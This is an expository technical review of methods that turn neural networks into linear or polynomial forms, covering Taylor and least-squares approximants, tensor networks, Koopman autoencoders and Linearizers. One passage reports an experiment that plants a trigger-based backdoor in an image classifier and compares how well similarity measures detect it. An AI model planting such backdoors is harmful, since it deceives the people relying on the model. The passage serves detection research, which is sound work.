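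NN2Poly works forward through a trained MLP. Each neuron in the first layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs, say u = w1x1 + w2x2. Substituting this sum into the expansion and multiplying out gives a polynomial in x1 and x2. For instance, the −u³/3 term contributes −w1²w2 to the coefficient of x1²x2. Each neuron in the second layer receives a weighted sum of such polynomials, which is another polynomial, and the procedure repeats up to the output. Morala and colleagues derive a general formula for the coefficients, which adds up all the ways of forming a given product from the terms of the previous layer.

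The degrees of the expansions multiply from layer to layer, so four hidden layers with third-order expansions would give a polynomial of degree 81. In practice, Morala and colleagues discard all terms above degree 2 or 3, which they justify by observing that the higher coefficients tend to be close to zero. This is truncation in Carleman's sense, although they present their method as an extension of earlier work on networks with one hidden layer.

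A Taylor expansion around zero is accurate only near zero, so Morala and colleagues restrict the network during training. They scale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1, and require the absolute values of the weights entering each hidden neuron to add up to 1. The neuron's weighted sum u then also stays between −1 and 1, and tanh keeps its output in the same range for the next layer. The method excludes ReLU because it has no derivative at zero. Morala and colleagues also tried softplus, a smoothed ReLU, but under the restriction their softplus networks had trouble learning the data.

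One test compared a restricted and an unrestricted network, each with three hidden layers of 100 tanh neurons, trained on 500 data points generated from the formula 4x1 − 3x2x3 plus a little noise. The polynomial closely matched the restricted network but not the unrestricted one. Over ten restricted networks, the two largest average coefficients belonged to x2x3 and x1, the two terms in the formula. So the method can recover which inputs interact, at least when the formula is this simple. However, the restriction made the network learn more slowly.

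They also tried real data, including a set of 54 map measurements for predicting which of seven types of forest covers a patch of land. The results show how Taylor expansions can go wrong:

| Degree of polynomial | Same prediction as the network |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 99.3% |
| 3 | 95.3% |

Adding cubic terms made the match worse, and for most forest types the squared error rose roughly tenfold. Morala and colleagues explain that a longer expansion can be accurate over a wider range, but its error grows faster outside that range.

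The first row is also less impressive than it looks. If a linear formula makes the same predictions as the network 99.3% of the time, there was very little interaction between inputs to explain. The restriction may be partly responsible, because tanh is close to a straight line near zero. The coefficients were still of some use. For aspen forest, the coefficient on elevation was negative, although aspen typically grows on high plains and mountains. The network never predicted aspen in the test set, and Morala and colleagues point to the odd coefficient as a way to notice such a failure.

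### Least-squares approximants

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, look for the polynomial with the smallest average squared error over a distribution of inputs. A Taylor expansion instead matches a function at one point, which is often the wrong goal. Minimizing average error works for ReLU despite its corner, because an average doesn't depend on the slope at a single point, and the network needs no special training.

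They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with known mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. They chose it because, among all distributions with that mean and covariance, the Gaussian requires the fewest assumptions about the data. It also lets them calculate the averages exactly.

Take the linear case first. The layer is f(x) = W2 σ(u) + b2, where u = W1x + b1 is the list of numbers that enter the nonlinearity. Ordinary regression says that the best linear approximation has the slope matrix

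M = Cov(f(x), x) Σ⁻¹.

The matrix W2 comes out of the covariance, which leaves the covariance between each σ(uᵢ) and each input xⱼ. This would normally be a difficult integral. But uᵢ and xⱼ are jointly Gaussian, so Stein's lemma applies:

Cov(σ(uᵢ), xⱼ) = E[σ'(uᵢ)] Cov(uᵢ, xⱼ).

In words, putting a Gaussian variable through a nonlinear function multiplies its covariance with any other variable by the function's average slope. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the average slope is just the probability pᵢ that neuron i is on. If uᵢ has mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ, then pᵢ = Φ(mᵢ/sᵢ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The covariance of u with x is W1Σ, so Σ cancels and

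M = W2 diag(p) W1,

where diag(p) is the diagonal matrix with the probabilities p1, p2 and so on along its diagonal. (Belrose and Rigg print the lemma in a form that requires the inputs to have mean zero. The covariance form above doesn't.)

The best linear approximation, M, is easy to interpret. It replaces the on-off matrix D, which depends on the input, with its average, so M is the average of the layer's local linearizations.

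The best linear approximation can still explain none of the variance in a layer's output, as happens with the two-neuron layer that computes the absolute value of x. For a standard Gaussian input, each neuron is on half the time, so the slope is ½ − ½ = 0 and the approximation is a constant, about 0.8. The best quadratic approximation, roughly 0.4 + 0.4x², explains 88% of the variance.

For the quadratic case, Belrose and Rigg make a longer list z, which contains the inputs and all their pairwise products. Any quadratic function of x is linear in z, apart from a constant, so the problem is again ordinary regression. It now needs averages such as E[σ(uᵢ) xₖ xₗ]. To find them, split xₖ into a part that uᵢ predicts and a remainder, xₖ = αₖ + βₖuᵢ + εₖ, and do the same for xₗ. For Gaussian variables, the remainders are independent of uᵢ. Multiplying out gives

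E[σ(uᵢ) xₖ xₗ] = βₖβₗ E[σ(uᵢ)uᵢ²] + (αₖβₗ + αₗβₖ) E[σ(uᵢ)uᵢ] + (αₖαₗ + Cov(εₖ, εₗ)) E[σ(uᵢ)].

Every average on the right involves only uᵢ, and these averages have known formulas when σ is ReLU or GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. (The paper prints the last bracket as a product, but it should be a sum.) The method extends to higher degrees and gated layers, so in principle it covers the MLP layers of current language models.

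Belrose and Rigg call the step from x to z a classic change of variables and don't mention Carleman, but z is Carleman's list of observables truncated at degree 2. Their regression is also close to the one in EDMD, except that it uses exact averages over an assumed distribution instead of averages over recorded examples.

### What the approximants found on MNIST

To test the method, Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on MNIST, saved copies throughout training, and computed linear and quadratic approximants for each copy. They modeled the images as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit, with the same means and covariances as the real classes. They then measured the fraction of the variance in the network's outputs that each approximant left unexplained.

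By the end of training, the quadratic approximant explained over 95% of the variance. Earlier, between steps 500 and 1,000, the linear approximant's unexplained variance began to rise sharply, and it kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic approximant's unexplained variance hardly changed over the same period. Belrose and Rigg infer that the network first learned mostly linear features and then went through a "quadratic phase", in which it learned to use pairwise interactions.

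Both approximants also improved during the first few hundred steps, as if the network were becoming simpler. This improvement disappeared when Belrose and Rigg measured error by KL divergence instead, so it may not mean much. The later rise in the linear error appeared on both measures.

Belrose and Rigg combined their closed-form method with gradient descent to get the quadratic results. They found the exact quadratic solution for Gaussian mixtures intractable on MNIST, where 784 pixels have over 300,000 pairwise products and the covariance matrix of those products has about 95 billion entries. So they first computed the coefficients for standard Gaussian inputs, which make that matrix diagonal, then improved them by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. The result should be close to the true optimum because the problem has no suboptimal local minima. But this method relies on sampling,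 much as EDMD does, so the quadratic coefficients no longer come from the weights alone.

The 95% figure also refers to synthetic images drawn from the mixture. This is a fairly mild objection for MNIST, since people find it hard to tell such images from real digits. It would be more serious for language models, which Belrose and Rigg don't test. They also say that degree 2 is the highest they can feasibly compute for large layers, so the method on its own is of little use if the best quadratic approximation is poor.

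Still, these results agree well with those of Sugishita and colleagues, whose fitted matrix recovered most of the lost accuracy on MNIST once they added squares and pairwise products. Results from two different methods thus suggest that networks trained on MNIST use mostly pairwise interactions.

### Stacks of polynomial layers

A model that is polynomial from the start avoids the approximation. Feeding one bilinear layer into another gives

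B2(y⊗y) = B2 (B1⊗B1)(x⊗x⊗x⊗x),

where y = B1(x⊗x) is the first layer's output. The degree doubles with each layer, so L layers give a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ. The formula is exact, and it needs no truncation because the network stops after L layers, while a differential equation keeps running. The difficulty is that the list of products quickly becomes enormous.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, get around this by never writing the list out. They keep the model as a tensor network, a set of small tensors joined along shared indices, and do their calculations on the small tensors. They call the architecture a χ-net. It runs as an ordinary deep network, but one can analyze it as a linear map on a space of products, which is the idea of lifting in other words. They compared it with ReLU networks on SVHN, a set of photographed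 house numbers that is much harder than MNIST:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

The χ-net is about two percentage points less accurate at most depths, although Dooms and colleagues describe the accuracy as equal. A purely linear model reaches only 23%, so the products account for much of the χ-net's accuracy.

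They then developed an algorithm that ranks the directions inside the model by how much they matter to the whole network. In the three-layer model, they could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. They also found that interactions with the constant 1 made up about 90% of the size of the first two layers' tensors. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so these two layers were mostly linear. The last layer did more of the multiplying, so an analyst looking for interactions in this model could start there.

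Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use the polynomial form to compare models. Two networks can have very different weights and compute the same function, for example because their neurons are in a different order. But two polynomials are the same function only if their coefficients match after averaging the coefficients of identical products. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore measure similarity by the angle between the two models' coefficient tensors. The similarity is 1 exactly when one model's output is the same positive multiple of the other's on every input. They compute it layer by layer, without building the full tensor.

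One of their experiments shows why it can help to need no data. They planted a backdoor in a bilinear SVHN model by training it to answer "9" whenever an image carried a small black diamond. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on normal images gave no sign of it. They then scored several measures by how sharply each separated copies of the model saved before the backdoor training from copies saved after it:

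| Measure of similarity | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure works best, but using it requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change from the weights and traced it to the right output. It needed a clean copy of the model for comparison, which the victim of a real attack may not have. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at finding the components responsible.

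They also applied the measure to a two-layer transformer trained on ordinary text, in which even the attention steps are polynomial. It is less clear whether much larger polynomial models can compete. In *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (2026), Logan Riggs, a co-author of the tensor similarity paper, trained language models of about 500 million parameters and found that the fully polynomial version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Nearly all of this increase came from the polynomial attention, and replacing only the MLP layers made almost no difference. Riggs lists several caveats, including that the polynomial attention had more parameters, and guesses that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better.

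An exact formula for a model is only a starting point for understanding it. In a later post, *If you're interpreting less than 1b parameter models*, Riggs recommends polynomial transformers to other interpretability researchers as easier to interpret, but says it is still very hard to reverse engineer a language task in one. Riggs can't yet interpret even one the size of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

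## The case for learning the lift

Polynomial coefficients are easy to interpret, but a wide layer needs far too many of them. Advocates of a learned lift attribute this problem to choosing the observables in advance. They instead train a second network to find coordinates in which the first network acts linearly, ideally with only a few more coordinates than the layer has dimensions.

The squaring map shows how much the choice of coordinates matters. No finite list of powers that includes x is closed under squaring. But if x is positive, the single observable ln x is enough, because ln(x²) = 2 ln x, so the matrix is just the number 2. For example, the logarithm of 3 is about 1.099, doubling it gives 2.197, and exponentiating that gives 9.

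Lifting x to ln x does not raise the dimension, but x is not a linear function of ln x, so recovering it takes a second nonlinear function, the exponential. Exact finite lifts that keep the original variables are rare. Learned lifts therefore usually don't keep them, and use a nonlinear decoder to recover them.

Nobody knows the equivalent of the logarithm for a trained layer, and a poor guess can produce large errors. *Adaptive Deep Koopman Operator for Vehicle Dynamics Modeling* (2026) makes the common criticism that a least-squares fit is fast but only as good as its basis functions, and that choosing those by hand is subjective. For example, when Kayal and Dashti tried a Gaussian lift on a language model, making the Gaussians 20 times wider raised the average error on unwhitened data from 64% to 1,183%.

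*Conformal Online Learning of Deep Koopman Linear Embeddings* (2025) credits the idea of learning the observables and the matrix together to four papers from 2017 to 2019 (Takeishi et al., Lusch et al., Yeung et al., and Otto and Rowley). The review *Koopman operator theory* (2026) describes the goal as finding a finite set of observables with closure.

A dictionary learned for another purpose may not have closure. Dhor and Chen point out in *Intrinsic Structure* that a standard sparse autoencoder's training objective doesn't account for what the next layer does to its features. When they added a penalty for lack of closure, the distance between the eigenvalues estimated from two halves of the data fell by 41%, with equally sparse features.

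### The Koopman autoencoder

Aswani and Jabari apply the idea to trained classifiers. They use residual MLPs, in which each block adds its output to its input, so the state has the same length at every depth. Their MNIST network has four blocks with states of 784 numbers, and their Yin-Yang network has four with states of 10. (Their version of Yin-Yang has three classes, because the dots in the symbol count as a separate class.)

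They record the state xᵢ after the first layer and the state xⱼ just before the last one. They center, scale and rotate these states to make them comparable, and then train an encoder φ, a square matrix K and a decoder φ⁻¹ together so that

xⱼ ≈ φ⁻¹(K φ(xᵢ)).

The encoder and decoder are small networks with one hidden layer each. The resulting surrogate replaces all four blocks at once, and the original last layer turns its prediction into a class. The symbol φ⁻¹ is slightly inaccurate, since the decoder is a separate network that learns to undo the encoder only approximately.

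The training minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

| Term | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | ‖x − φ⁻¹(φ(x))‖² | Decoding an encoded state returns the state |
| Linearity | ‖φ(xⱼ) − K φ(xᵢ)‖² | K takes the first state's observables to the last state's |
| Prediction | ‖xⱼ − φ⁻¹(K φ(xᵢ))‖² | The whole surrogate gives the right output |
| Isometry | (‖x‖² − ‖φ(x)‖²)² | Encoding keeps the shape of the data |

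The reconstruction and isometry terms apply to both xᵢ and xⱼ. An encoder that returned zero for every input would satisfy the linearity term perfectly, so that term would be useless alone. The reconstruction and prediction terms rule out such an encoder.

Koopman autoencoders don't usually have an isometry term. Aswani and Jabari added one to preserve the distances between states, although its formula compares only the length of each vector before and after encoding, and matching lengths doesn't guarantee that distances are preserved. The term still seems to help. They trained versions with weights of 0, 0.001 and 1 on it, and the version with a weight of 1 kept the shape of the original data best.

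The surrogates lose little accuracy:

| Task | Length of state | Observables | Surrogate | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin-Yang | 10 | 20 | 98.75% | 99.31% |
| MNIST | 784 | 800 | 98.53% | 99.03% |

On MNIST, the lift adds only 16 numbers to the state, although the encoder and decoder have about 3.2 million weights. The surrogate loses half a percentage point while replacing four blocks. The delay-coordinate method of Aswani and colleagues lost at least 1.4 points on MNIST while replacing a single layer. The networks were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it favors the learned lift.

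However, accuracy is weaker evidence of fidelity here than usual. The states just before the last layer of a well-trained classifier often gather into tight clusters, one for each class. This is called neural collapse, and Aswani and Jabari observe it strongly in their MNIST network. A surrogate that sends each image to roughly the right cluster will get the class right, even if it loses everything that distinguishes one handwritten 4 from another. The Yin-Yang network doesn't show this collapse, so its result is somewhat more informative, but the task is tiny. A plain linear map between the same two states would be a useful baseline for both networks.

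### Intermediate steps

Aswani and Jabari don't train K directly. They train another matrix, G, of the same size and set

K = exp(G/k)ᵏ,

where exp is the matrix exponential and k is a number of steps. Multiplying the observables by exp(G/k) once takes them one step along the path from the first state to the last. For the squaring map, K is 2, so with k = 2 each step multiplies ln x by √2. Starting from 3, the first step gives about 4.73 and the second gives 9. Decoding after every step gives k − 1 intermediate states to compare with the network's own layers.

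Aswani and Jabari say that this form is not restrictive, because one can still apply the whole of K at once. K is a matrix exponential, so it always has an inverse and can shrink a direction but not remove it. They rely on that inverse when they edit K to make the surrogate forget a class.

To compare the intermediate states with real layers, they link every pair of data points closer than some threshold and count the disconnected groups. This count is the zeroth Betti number, a basic measure of topology. A classifier has to gather thousands of scattered images into a few groups, so the count should fall from layer to layer. The work's poster, Aswani (2025), gives the counts for MNIST. The autoencoder took ten steps, so two of the entries below give a range between neighboring steps.

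| Part of the way through | Network's layers | Autoencoder's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8,594 | 8,633 |
| One quarter | 2,487 | 2,305–5,153 |
| Half | 123 | 206 |
| Three quarters | 10 | 11–19 |
| End | 11 | 9 |

The two declines are very similar, even though the autoencoder was trained only on the two ends of the path. Much of this similarity comes from the ends themselves, because any path that starts with about 8,600 pieces, finishes with about ten and gathers the points gradually would show this kind of decline, even if it moved individual points quite differently from the network. The two columns also use slightly different thresholds, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Aswani and Jabari suggest training on the states of every layer to make the middle of the path more faithful to the network.

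### The Linearizer

The encoder and decoder of a Koopman autoencoder don't undo each other exactly, so errors can build up when someone chains several surrogates together. Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, avoid this problem with an architecture that they call the Linearizer:

f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x)).

A is a matrix, and g_x and g_y are invertible networks, which can be run backwards exactly. A typical invertible block splits its input into two parts, leaves one unchanged, and uses it to compute a scale and a shift for the other. The inverse recomputes the scale and shift from the unchanged part, which is still in the output, and undoes them. Any network, however complicated, can compute the scale and shift. Berman and colleagues use six invertible blocks in each g. Such networks output as many numbers as they take in, so the lift doesn't raise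 the dimension.

A Linearizer is usually nonlinear in the ordinary sense, since f(x1 + x2) need not equal f(x1) + f(x2). It is exactly linear under new definitions of addition and scaling:

x1 ⊕ x2 = g⁻¹(g(x1) + g(x2)),

a ⊙ x = g⁻¹(a g(x)).

Inputs use the definitions with g_x in place of g, and outputs use the ones with g_y. Then

f(x1 ⊕ x2) = g_y⁻¹(A(g_x(x1) + g_x(x2))) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x1) + A g_x(x2)) = f(x1) ⊕ f(x2),

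and a similar calculation works for scaling.

Squaring positive numbers is again a simple example, with g_x = g_y = ln and A = 2. Adding logarithms multiplies the numbers, so the new addition is ordinary multiplication, and the new scaling raises x to the power a. The linearity of f becomes the familiar rule (x1x2)² = x1²x2².

The main practical benefit is composition. Suppose f1 has the matrix A1 and f2 has the matrix A2, and the output coordinates of f1 are the input coordinates of f2. Then

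f2(f1(x)) = g_z⁻¹(A2 g_y(g_y⁻¹(A1 g_x(x)))) = g_z⁻¹(A2 A1 g_x(x)).

The inner g_y and its inverse cancel, which leaves a product of two matrices. If a Linearizer uses the same g on both sides, applying it N times raises A to the power N. This construction provides closure by design, so there is no need to search for a dictionary that has it.

Other properties of A carry over to f. For example, if the input and output use the same g, applying f twice has the same effect as applying it once if and only if A² = A. Berman and colleagues used this to build an image generator that leaves its own outputs unchanged.

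They also prove that for any finite dataset, some Linearizer fits it as closely as one likes, although the architecture can't represent every function. They find that for a single fixed function, the two invertible networks can do most of what A would otherwise do.

### One-step image generation

Berman and colleagues demonstrate composition with flow matching, a method for turning random noise into images. The network takes a partly formed image x at time t and outputs a velocity, the direction in which the image should change. Generating an image usually starts from noise and takes many small steps. Each step runs the network again and adds a little of the velocity to the image.

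With a Linearizer, g stays the same throughout and only the matrix A_t depends on time. In the new coordinates, a step of size h is

g(new x) = (I + h A_t) g(x).

A hundred steps therefore multiply g(x) by a hundred matrices. One can multiply these together in advance to get a single matrix B, and then generate each image as g⁻¹(B g(noise)).

The table below shows the results on 64×64-pixel photographs of faces. The score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better.

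| Sampling method | FID |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 405 |
| 10 steps | 152 |
| 100 steps | 127 |
| 100 steps collapsed into one | 131 |
| 1,000 steps collapsed into one | 123 |

Taking a single large step gives very poor images. Collapsing 100 small steps into one matrix is about as fast as a single step and almost matches the full procedure, with a score of 131 against 127. The two would be identical in exact arithmetic, so the gap probably comes from rounding or other implementation details. Using 1,000 steps takes more computation to produce B but no more for each image, and it gives the best score in the table.

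Berman and colleagues acknowledge that their image quality is not yet competitive. They present the experiment as a demonstration of the theory, and it works well as one. They also list the difficulty of training invertible networks as a limitation.

### Pseudo-invertible networks

A color image with 64 pixels on each side contains 12,288 numbers, and an invertible network can't shorten that list. Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, let g discard some of them. Their basic block splits its input into parts u and v and outputs only

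y = s(v)·u + t(v),

where s and t are networks, s is always positive, and the multiplication is entry by entry. To go backwards, a further network guesses v from y, and the block solves for u:

u = (y − t(v)) / s(v).

Running the block forwards on this u and v gives y again, whatever the guess for v was. If g† is the backward pass, then g(g†(y)) always equals y, but g†(g(x)) usually differs from x because the forward pass discards the original v.

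Two such models that share g can still be composed, because composition only requires the g(g†(…)) between A2 and A1 to cancel, and it still does. The new addition and scaling now apply only to inputs that g† can produce, which form a smaller space with as many dimensions as the list that the matrix acts on.

Ehrlich and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces:

| | Linearizer | Pseudo-invertible version |
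|---|---|---|
| Numbers the matrix acts on | 12,288 | 128 |
| Parameters in the whole model | 102.4 million | 74.0 million |
| FID, 100 steps | 127 | 110.4 |
| FID, 100 steps collapsed into one | 131 | 124.5 |
| FID, 1,000 steps collapsed into one | 123 | 113.2 |

The pseudo-invertible version does better on every row. Unlike most lifts, it also uses far fewer coordinates than the input has, which should make its matrix easier to study. But collapsing 100 steps raises its FID by 14 points, compared with 4 for the original Linearizer. Algebraically, collapsing should cause no loss in either case, so the exact cancellation may be harder to achieve in practice than in theory.

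### Imitating a network or training a new one

A Koopman autoencoder imitates an existing network. The one-step face generators were instead trained from scratch in the new form, so their matrices describe only those models, as with bilinear layers.

Berman and colleagues also trained a Linearizer to copy a network that redraws photographs in the style of a painting. The Linearizer uses the same g_x and g_y for every style and a separate matrix for each one. Averaging two matrices blends their styles.

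They also copied three encoders that describe images of simple shapes by properties such as position and size. The copies scored about the same as the originals on standard measures of how cleanly an encoder separates those properties. One copy differed most from its original, scoring 0.69 instead of 0.59 on one measure and 0.80 instead of 0.83 on another. A perfect copy would have matched the original on both, so the higher score doesn't show that the copy is faithful. The copy is exactly linear in the new sense, but it only approximates the encoder that someone might want to understand.

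The most impressive imitation so far is of a whole image generator. In *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling*, Berman, Naiman and colleagues (2025) imitate EDM, a diffusion model that runs its network 35 times to produce a small image. They use EDM to generate many pairs of starting noise and finished image, then train an encoder, a matrix and a decoder to turn the noise into the image in a single pass. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this surrogate has an FID of 4.97, or 4.68 with a matrix factored into eigenvalues and eigenvectors, compared with 2.04 for EDM. On faces the same size as the Linearizer's, but from a different collection, the surrogate has an FID of 6.54 and EDM has 2.47.

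These images are much better than the Linearizer's, but the method loses exact composition. It uses separate encoders for noise and images, and its decoder is only approximately an inverse. Its training also includes a term that rewards realistic images.

The surrogate also matches EDM fairly well in a direct comparison. Given the same noise, the two produce pictures with a mean squared difference of 0.009, compared with 0.57 for randomly matched pictures. But the training pairs contain only the starting noise and the finished image, so the matrix summarizes what EDM does from end to end and gives no direct information about any of its layers.

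## The objection that lifting only moves the nonlinearity

A Koopman autoencoder makes a network linear with the help of two other nonlinear networks, which can seem like cheating. Much the same objection applies to every lift. It is easiest to see with a lift that nobody would seriously propose. For any function f, let

ψ(x) = (x, f(x)).

The matrix [0 I] drops the first part of this list and keeps the second, so it maps ψ(x) to f(x). This makes f exactly linear in ψ(x) for every input, with a finite dictionary and no fitting. Because [0 I] works for any layer, trained or not, the existence of an exact linear form is not evidence that a layer is simple or that anyone can understand it.

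A similar trick works for whole networks. Suppose the layers turn an input x0 into x1, then x2, and so on up to the output xL, with zeros added to make these vectors equally long. The lift is (x0, x1, …, xL), and the matrix moves every entry one place to the left and puts zeros in the last place. Each application advances the first entry by one layer, so after L applications the first entry is the network's output. Every network with L layers of that width has the same matrix, and its eigenvalues are all zero.

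More reasonable lifts have the same feature to some degree. If f(x) = Mψ(x), then every output of the layer is a weighted sum of observables. Computing f(x) from ψ(x) takes only one matrix multiplication, so any nonlinearity in f must already be in ψ. *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) proves that if a system has an exact finite lift that allows linear recovery of the state x, then it also has one that consists of x followed by other functions of x. The nonlinear part of the map is then a weighted sum of those other functions. In the earlier example with λ and μ, the lift was (x1, x2, x1²), and the nonlinear part of the map was a multiple of x1².

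### Hidden neurons as a lift

An MLP layer, W2 σ(W1x + b1) + b2, already has this form. Its neurons are the observables:

ψ(x) = (1, σ(W1x + b1)).

The matrix is W2, with b2 as an extra column for the constant 1. This lift is finite and exact, and training has already produced it. For the two-neuron layer that computes the absolute value of x, the observables are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the matrix is [1 1].

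A linear form is not enough to make a layer interpretable. The output of an MLP layer is already linear in its neuron activations, and column j of W2 shows exactly what neuron j adds to each output. MLP layers are still hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it difficult to work out what activates it.

A new lift therefore has to improve on the neurons. Its observables could be easier to understand. It could also have closure, which the neurons lack. The next layer applies σ again, so its neurons are not weighted sums of the previous layer's neurons.

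### Published versions of the objection

Parts of this argument have been published. Dhor and Chen, who apply Koopman methods to language models, describe the operator in *Intrinsic Structure* as "transferring the nonlinearity to the lifting from states to observables", though they don't mean this as a criticism. Of their two conditions on a dictionary, they treat closure as the substantive one and point out that essentially any trained dictionary meets the other, linear independence.

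In *Data-Driven Linearization of Dynamical Systems*, Haller and Kaszás (2024) object to the usual justification of DMD and EDMD, which is that the Koopman operator K is linear. K is linear in the observable for a fixed initial state, but fitting a matrix requires a map that is linear in the state for fixed observables.

A bending beam illustrates the difference. Measuring the position of its tip in millimeters instead of meters multiplies the first measurement and every later one by 1,000. This is an instance of K's linearity, and it holds even if the beam moves chaotically. Likewise, changing the units of a layer's output rescales that output, whatever the layer computes, but doubling the layer's input need not double its output.

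Haller and Kaszás add that K is "as much nonlinear as it is linear", because it also preserves nonlinear operations on observables. For example, K(g²) = (Kg)². Squaring a fluid's speed at a later time lets us find its kinetic energy at that time, but this does not imply that the fluid has quadratic dynamics.

A fitted matrix is linear but usually loses this second property. For example, the matrix fitted by hand to a ReLU with the dictionary (1, x, x²) predicts, at x = 2, a new x of 3 and a new x² of 3, although the square of 3 is 9.

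Finally, Haller and Kaszás point out that when the observable is the state itself, the infinite-dimensional linear equation turns back into the original nonlinear one, so the linear version is at least as hard to solve. They still accept changing coordinates, and their own method looks for nonlinear coordinates that make the dominant behavior linear, typically near a point of rest. But they argue that the linearity of K does not show that such coordinates exist or that a given dictionary contains them.

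### A parallel result in interpretability

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves a similar result about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher applies an invertible map φ to a hidden state and picks some of the resulting numbers to represent a variable in the algorithm. They replace those numbers with the corresponding ones from a different input, undo φ, and run the rest of the network. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, that counts as evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

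Most researchers require φ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues show that if φ can be any invertible function, the test becomes trivial. Under fairly mild assumptions (for example, that different inputs always produce different hidden states), every algorithm that solves a task passes the test for every network that solves it.

Their experiments suggest that this is also a problem in practice. In one task, a language model has to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". They tested a simple algorithm for this task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a reversible neural network as φ. The algorithm passed perfectly on randomly initialized models of every size. These models had learned nothing, so the success must have come from φ.

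The theorem is about algorithms, so it doesn't directly cover lifts. But φ has almost the same role as the invertible networks in a Linearizer, and it is reasonable to worry that a powerful enough lift could also add structure that the original layer lacks. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn φ from limited data. On a smaller task, one algorithm stayed near 50% with every φ that Sutter and colleagues tried, probably because φ wasn't powerful enough.

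A more encouraging finding from the same paper is that simpler versions of φ became sufficient as the 410-million-parameter model trained, and a linear φ came close to passing only once the model was fully trained. So finding the simplest map that works can be informative, even when showing that one exists is not.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs some assumption about how networks encode information, but researchers don't agree on what to assume. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists commonly use linear maps to compare brains with models, though some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive.

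### The nonlinearity in delay coordinates

For a pendulum, delay coordinates avoid the objection. Stacking earlier positions doesn't require a nonlinear formula, and the positions are measurements, so nobody has to compute them.

Mezić (2020), in *Koopman Operator, Geometry, and Learning*, writes the lift as the values of an observable g at successive steps:

(g(x), g(F(x)), g(F(F(x))), …).

If g returns the whole state and the list stops after two entries, the list is (x, F(x)), the trivial lift. Such lists can still be very useful in physics. A theorem by Floris Takens, which Mezić cites, implies that 2m + 1 successive values of one measurement are typically enough to identify the state of an m-dimensional system, so a short history can replace unmeasured quantities. But in a network every quantity is already available, and the history would have to be computed.

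Aswani and colleagues compute the lift with ten Linear+ReLU layers that they insert between F0 and the layer they want to replace, F1. All ten must still run when the fitted model replaces F1, so this removes only F1's own ReLUs. A shorter delay wouldn't change this, because the states just before F1 come from the last inserted layers, which depend on all the earlier ones.

The first replaced layer in the Yin-Yang network has 6 neurons, and each layer inserted before it has 8. The "linear" replacement therefore removes 6 ReLUs but needs 80 others.

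These 80 ReLUs are also the only source of nonlinearity between the output of F0 and the prediction, because the prediction is linear in that output and the outputs of the inserted layers. The reported accuracies don't even rule out that the inserted layers do F1's computation before F1 is applied. Their training requires only that F1 give the right output when it acts on the last inserted state. F1's ReLUs might have no negative numbers to remove on that state, which would make F1 easy to replace with a matrix.

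### The Linearizer's matrix

A Linearizer, f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x)), has its nonlinearity in g_x and g_y. Berman and colleagues show in three steps that, for a single function, A contributes very little.

1. Write A as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. U and V are rotations (possibly with reflections), and Σ is zero except for the singular values on its diagonal.
2. Replace g_x with Vᵀg_x and g_y with Uᵀg_y. Both are still invertible and f is unchanged, but the matrix in the middle is now Σ.
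3. Let the networks absorb the scaling by the nonzero singular values as well. Only zeros and ones remain on the diagonal.

The number of ones is the rank of A, the number of independent directions it preserves. Berman and colleagues conclude that, in this sense, A determines only the rank.

We can sometimes learn little about a function from its matrix. For squaring positive numbers, the matrix is 2 if g_x and g_y are both ln, but it is 1 if g_x is 2 ln x and g_y is still ln. For cubing, the matrix is also 1 if g_x is 3 ln x and g_y is ln, so we can't tell from the matrix alone whether the function squares or cubes its input.

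The matrix A matters more if the same network g appears on both sides, because g⁻¹ must then undo any rotation absorbed into g. Berman and colleagues show that A can still be made diagonal, if it is diagonalizable, but that its eigenvalues stay the same. For squaring with g = ln, the eigenvalue is 2.

However, local linearization may give the same eigenvalues. Let x0 be the point where g(x0) = 0. Then f(x0) = g⁻¹(A·0) = x0, so f leaves this point where it is. If g and its inverse are smooth, the chain rule gives

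J = G⁻¹AG,

where J is the Jacobian of f at x0 and G is the Jacobian of g there. So J and A have the same eigenvalues. For squaring, x0 is 1, and the derivative of x² at 1 is indeed 2. The Linearizer's advantage over local linearization is that it covers inputs far from x0, but that part of the description is in g.

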